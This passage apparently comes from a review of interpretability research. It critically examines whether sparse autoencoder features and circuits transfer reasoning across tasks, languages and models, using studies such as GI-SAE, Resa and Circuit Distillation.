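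Shi and colleagues don't report a control in which they remove or amplify equally strong random features, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model alone. They also don't report scores on the full question sets. Their results show that the selected features can influence answers in seven tasks, including two they did not use for selection, but not that the features carry reasoning from mathematics to other subjects. All seven tasks are multiple-choice, so the shared features might concern how the model picks an option.

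### A feature from word problems on other benchmarks

He and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring complete tests. In each model, they used GSM8K word problems to find a feature for starting step-by-step answers, then steered with it at the same strength on logic puzzles about the order of three objects and on GPQA. The table shows accuracy in percent for a direct answer, a direct answer with steering, and a step-by-step prompt.

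| Model | Logic, direct | Logic, steered | Logic, step-by-step | GPQA, direct | GPQA, steered | GPQA, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 | 61.6 | 77.2 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 | 41.9 | 44.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.6 | 66.4 | 82.8 | 26.7 | 24.7 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.2 | 88.4 | 98.8 | 32.8 | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.6 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
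| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 32.3 | 33.3 | 24.4 |

Steering improved five of the six models on the logic puzzles, by 5 to 27 points. On GPQA, steering mostly failed to help, but the step-by-step prompt also lowered every model's score. Several models wrote close to 500 tokens on average with that prompt, so a length limit may have cut off many answers. GPQA is therefore a poor test of whether the feature carries over. The logic results are better evidence of transfer, but they could also come from a feature that makes the model write out its steps. Writing out steps helps on many tasks, even if the steps have nothing in common.

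### Aligning features across languages

Translated problems offer a stricter test, because they require the same reasoning but most of the wording differs. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found SAE features for grammatical concepts that very different languages share. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested whether features shared by translated mathematics problems are also interchangeable.

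They had five models with up to 4 billion parameters solve 250 word problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the 60 to 202 problems that it solved in all six languages. They trained two TopK SAEs at each chosen layer, an ordinary one and a geometry-invariant one (GI-SAE), which also learns to give similar codes to tokens from the same problem. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the codes for tokens i and j, divided by 0.1, the extra loss for token i is

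−log(sum of exp(sᵢⱼ) over tokens from the same problem / sum of exp(sᵢⱼ) over all other tokens)

Suppose token i has one partner from the same problem and one from a different problem. If its cosine similarity to both is 0.7, the loss is about 0.69. If the similarity is 0.9 for the same-problem partner and 0.5 for the other, the loss is about 0.02. A feature for the subject of a word problem could also lower the loss, because the same-problem partner doesn't have to come from another language or from the same reasoning step.

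To test interchangeability, the researchers took two solutions to the same problem in different languages and found the features active in both. They replaced these features' values in one solution with those from the other, kept the error term, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They subtracted the change from swaps within one language, then divided the result by the number of replaced features. Lower values mean the features are more interchangeable. The table shows the share of active features that two languages had in common, and how often the GI-SAE's features were more interchangeable than the ordinary SAE's.

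| Model | Shared, ordinary SAE | Shared, GI-SAE | Layers where the GI-SAE did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |

The GI-SAE made the codes for different languages more similar at nearly every layer. The increase was largest in Llama, but Llama's features became more interchangeable at fewer than half of the layers. Gemma's features became less interchangeable at every layer. At layer 25, exchanging the shared values changed Gemma's most likely next token in 17.6% of cases with the ordinary SAE and in 52.4% with the GI-SAE. Features can therefore be active on the same problems in two languages without having interchangeable values.

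Even the consistent result for Qwen needs careful interpretation, because the measure divides the total change by the number of features. At layer 17 of Qwen3 1.7B, the change per feature fell from 0.046 to 0.029, which counts as an improvement. But the average number of shared features rose from about 19 to 47, so the total change increased from about 0.88 to 1.36.

Control swaps suggest that the features carry some information about the specific problem. At seven representative layers, values from a different problem were more disruptive than values from the same problem in all seven tests of the GI-SAE and in five of seven tests of the ordinary SAE. But when Bogdanov and Huang inspected the most consistently shared features, they found that these mainly marked sentence endings, reasoning steps and phrases that introduce an answer. The strongest were concentrated near the end of the solution.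 These features follow the structure of a written solution across languages, which is different from carrying out its calculations.

### Steering with features from another language

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, tried to use such features to improve answers. They took problems that a model solved in English or Spanish but not in Korean, Thai, Vietnamese or Swahili, and recorded the most active feature at layer 20 for each token. They kept features that appeared in the successful solutions but never in the failed ones, and discarded the most common half, which often reflected general writing patterns. While the model answered in the weaker language, they added each remaining feature in proportion to how much more active it was in correct English or Spanish solutions.

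The table shows accuracy in percent for Gemma 2 9B on 311 problems from MATH-500. The model scored 56.9% in English.

| Features added | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Selected features | 49.2 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| Most common features | 46.0 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| Random features | 47.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 |
| Selected features, reversed | 46.6 | 47.3 | 47.0 |

With the selected features, the model solved three more problems in Thai, ten more in Korean and eleven more in Vietnamese. Random features did slightly better than the selected ones in Vietnamese, so only the Korean result clearly favours the selection method. The researchers also used the benchmarks' correct and incorrect answers to choose the features, which could have inflated the gains.

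Suppressing the features during English reasoning gave clearer results. Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points, depending on which language pair the features came from. Suppressing random features lowered it by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

Of the 28 features chosen for Korean, 25 were active in both languages, and some represented concepts such as quantity or equality. These features may help the model recognise what a problem requires without performing the reasoning that follows. Song and colleagues changed the language but not the task, and they describe transfer between tasks as an open question.

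### Resa: passing reasoning ability through an SAE

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) use an SAE to train a model instead of steering it. They train the SAE on one layer of a source model, using questions and final answers without any reasoning steps, then freeze it and insert it at the same layer of a target model. Next, they train low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the weights in every layer, so that the target model makes the same predictions with and without the SAE. They then remove the SAE and keep the adapters.

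The target was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged 41.2% over six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. A version trained further with reinforcement learning scored 48.2%. With that version as the source, the Resa model scored 47.3%. Fine-tuning on the same questions and answers without an SAE gave 39.0%.

When Wang and colleagues used the original R1-Distill model as both source and target, with an SAE trained from scratch, the result was 48.1%, so the stronger source model was unnecessary. They conclude that the ability was already latent in the model and that their method brings it out rather than transferring it from the stronger model.

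It is less clear that reasoning features are responsible for the gain. An SAE that other researchers had trained on general data produced more than half of it, with a score of 45.0%. Part of the improvement might come from training the model to tolerate any imperfect reconstruction of its activations. The scores also vary unpredictably. With one type of SAE, source models with 0, 1 and 10 steps of reinforcement learning gave scores of 44.7%, 48.0% and 44.4%, respectively.

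R1-Distill scored 47.9% and 47.5% with adapters trained on two other Qwen models and attached without further training. The adapters transfer something useful between related models, but they change every layer, and nobody has traced which computations they alter.

### Three clusters of layers

To find out which layers work best for this method, Wang and colleagues counted the features that were active on the two tokens marking the beginning and end of a model's reasoning and nowhere else in a standard prompt. They called these "reasoning features", although a feature that simply detects the two markers would fit the definition equally well. They then trained 26 Resa models, each with an SAE at a different layer.

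The best model used layer 18, which had no such features. Layer 19 had five, the most of any layer, and gave an average result. Across all 26 layers, the correlation between the number of features and the score is about −0.2, based on the published figures.

The researchers argue that the overall pattern is still informative. They fitted three bell curves to the feature counts of the original R1-Distill model and three to the scores of the 26 models. The feature curves were centred at layers 4.9, 14.5 and 22.7, and the score curves at layers 5.6, 15.1 and 23.0. They conclude that reasoning is organised into three clusters of layers.

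This match is weak evidence, because the scores were nearly flat, ranging only from 45.5% to 49.4%. The reported entropies, 3.194 for the features and 3.202 for the scores, are also close to the 3.258 that a perfectly even spread over 26 layers would give. Three bell curves would probably fit almost any such flat distribution in a similar way. Dividing layers 2 to 27 into three equal parts gives centres at 5.8, 14.5 and 23.2, close to the fitted ones.

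### Using a reasoning model to guide its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) separate the ability to perform a reasoning step from the decision to use it. They train an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Each feature stands for a type of step, such as checking a result. For each type, they train a steering vector in the base model.

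If the base and reasoning models agree on the next token, the system writes it. If they disagree, the system uses the most active SAE feature in the reasoning model to choose which vector to add to the base model. This recovered about 76% of the difference in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, and about 11% when it was trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

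Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation adds new ones. Their small SAEs also avoid much of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. For one model, 93% of the features matched between training runs with different seeds. However, the reasoning model still has to process the text and make decisions throughout, and the steering vectors are trained on its tokens. The base model therefore relies on continuous guidance rather than on an ability stored in a few transferred features.

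### Whether anyone has transferred a circuit

All these attempts to improve answers read features from one layer at a time. Shi and colleagues' crosscoder covers three models, but only the middle layer of each. Bogdanov and Huang studied many layers, but with a separate SAE for each. Resa changes weights in every layer, although its SAE covers only one.

Kharlapenko and colleagues traced a circuit through several layers of one model. In their prompts with arrows, some features detect which task the earlier examples demonstrate. These act through attention and MLP blocks to activate the features that carry out the task. Disabling the detecting features also disabled the features they activate. But the researchers did not use this circuit to improve another task.

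*Circuit Distillation* (2025) comes closest to moving a circuit, though between models rather than tasks. It trains attention heads in a small model to match those in a larger model's circuits for tracking objects and for reasoning about other people's beliefs. The method changed only 11% to 15% of the small model's heads and worked better than training the small model to copy the larger model's outputs. It uses attention heads instead of SAE features, and researchers must already know the circuit.

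*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) has the more limited aim of predicting one model's circuit from another's. It describes a circuit as a list of scores for how important each part of a model is, and trains a mapping from one model's scores to the other's. This could save researchers from having to search for the circuit again in the second model, but it doesn't give that model any new ability.

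None of these studies traces a circuit of features across several layers on one reasoning task and then uses it to improve performance on another. Such a transfer could fail even between examples of the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found circuits for two examples of subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 and swapped them. Both swapped circuits should have raised the model's measured preference for the plural. One kept about three-quarters of the original circuit's effect, but the other pushed the preference in the opposite direction, from 0.12 to −0.22.
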